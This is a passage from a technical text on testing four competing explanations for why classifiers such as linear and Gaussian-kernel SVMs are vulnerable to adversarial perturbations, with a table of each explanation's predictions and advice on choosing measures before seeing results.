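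For each classifier, the experimenter would record robust accuracy at a range of perturbation sizes, under both L2 and L-infinity limits. For linear SVMs on pixels, the experimenter would compute the exact distance from each image to the decision boundary. For the others, the experimenter would report a range for that distance, from the best certified lower bound to the smallest successful attack. Human judges would check a sample of attacked photographs from every classifier.

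### What each argument predicts

The four arguments give different answers to the same changes in the test, although some predict only a tendency.

| Change in the test | Linear scoring | High-dimensional geometry | Sparse training data | Data and learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More examples, same features | Little effect | Helps only as errors become rarer | Attacks that leave the true score unchanged need ever longer perturbations | Helps if the learner was fitting noise |
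| More features, same examples | A smaller change per feature is enough | Attacks get shorter relative to the input if features vary independently | Weights become less accurate, so attacks get shorter | Depends on what the new features contain |
| Different regularisation, similar accuracy | Little effect | Same upper limit | Some effect | Large effect |
| Gaussian kernel instead of a linear SVM, similar accuracy | More robust | Same upper limit | Little gain if examples are too few | More robust if the best boundary is curved |
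| Attack made on one SVM, tried on another trained on separate data | Often works | No clear prediction | Mostly fails unless the true class changes | Works if both rely on the same features |

The geometric argument is the hardest to test because its theorems give only upper limits on robustness. A classifier that is less robust than the limit is consistent with them. If one exceeded the apparent limit, the theorems would still hold, and the data would be less concentrated than the experimenter had assumed. The limit is known for the synthetic normal data, so a test there can usefully measure how far below it each classifier falls.

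Varying the number of training examples should be the clearest way to tell whether linear scoring or sparse data makes a classifier vulnerable, but only with the right measure. In the example with 1,000 features, going from 200 to 2,000 examples raises the length of an unrestricted attack on a class mean from 2.4 to 2.9. An experimenter who measured only that would see little benefit and might blame linearity. Over the same range, the length of an attack that leaves the true score unchanged rises from 4.0 to about 12.7, as expected if sparse data is the cause. The experimenter should therefore choose the measures before seeing the results, and report both.
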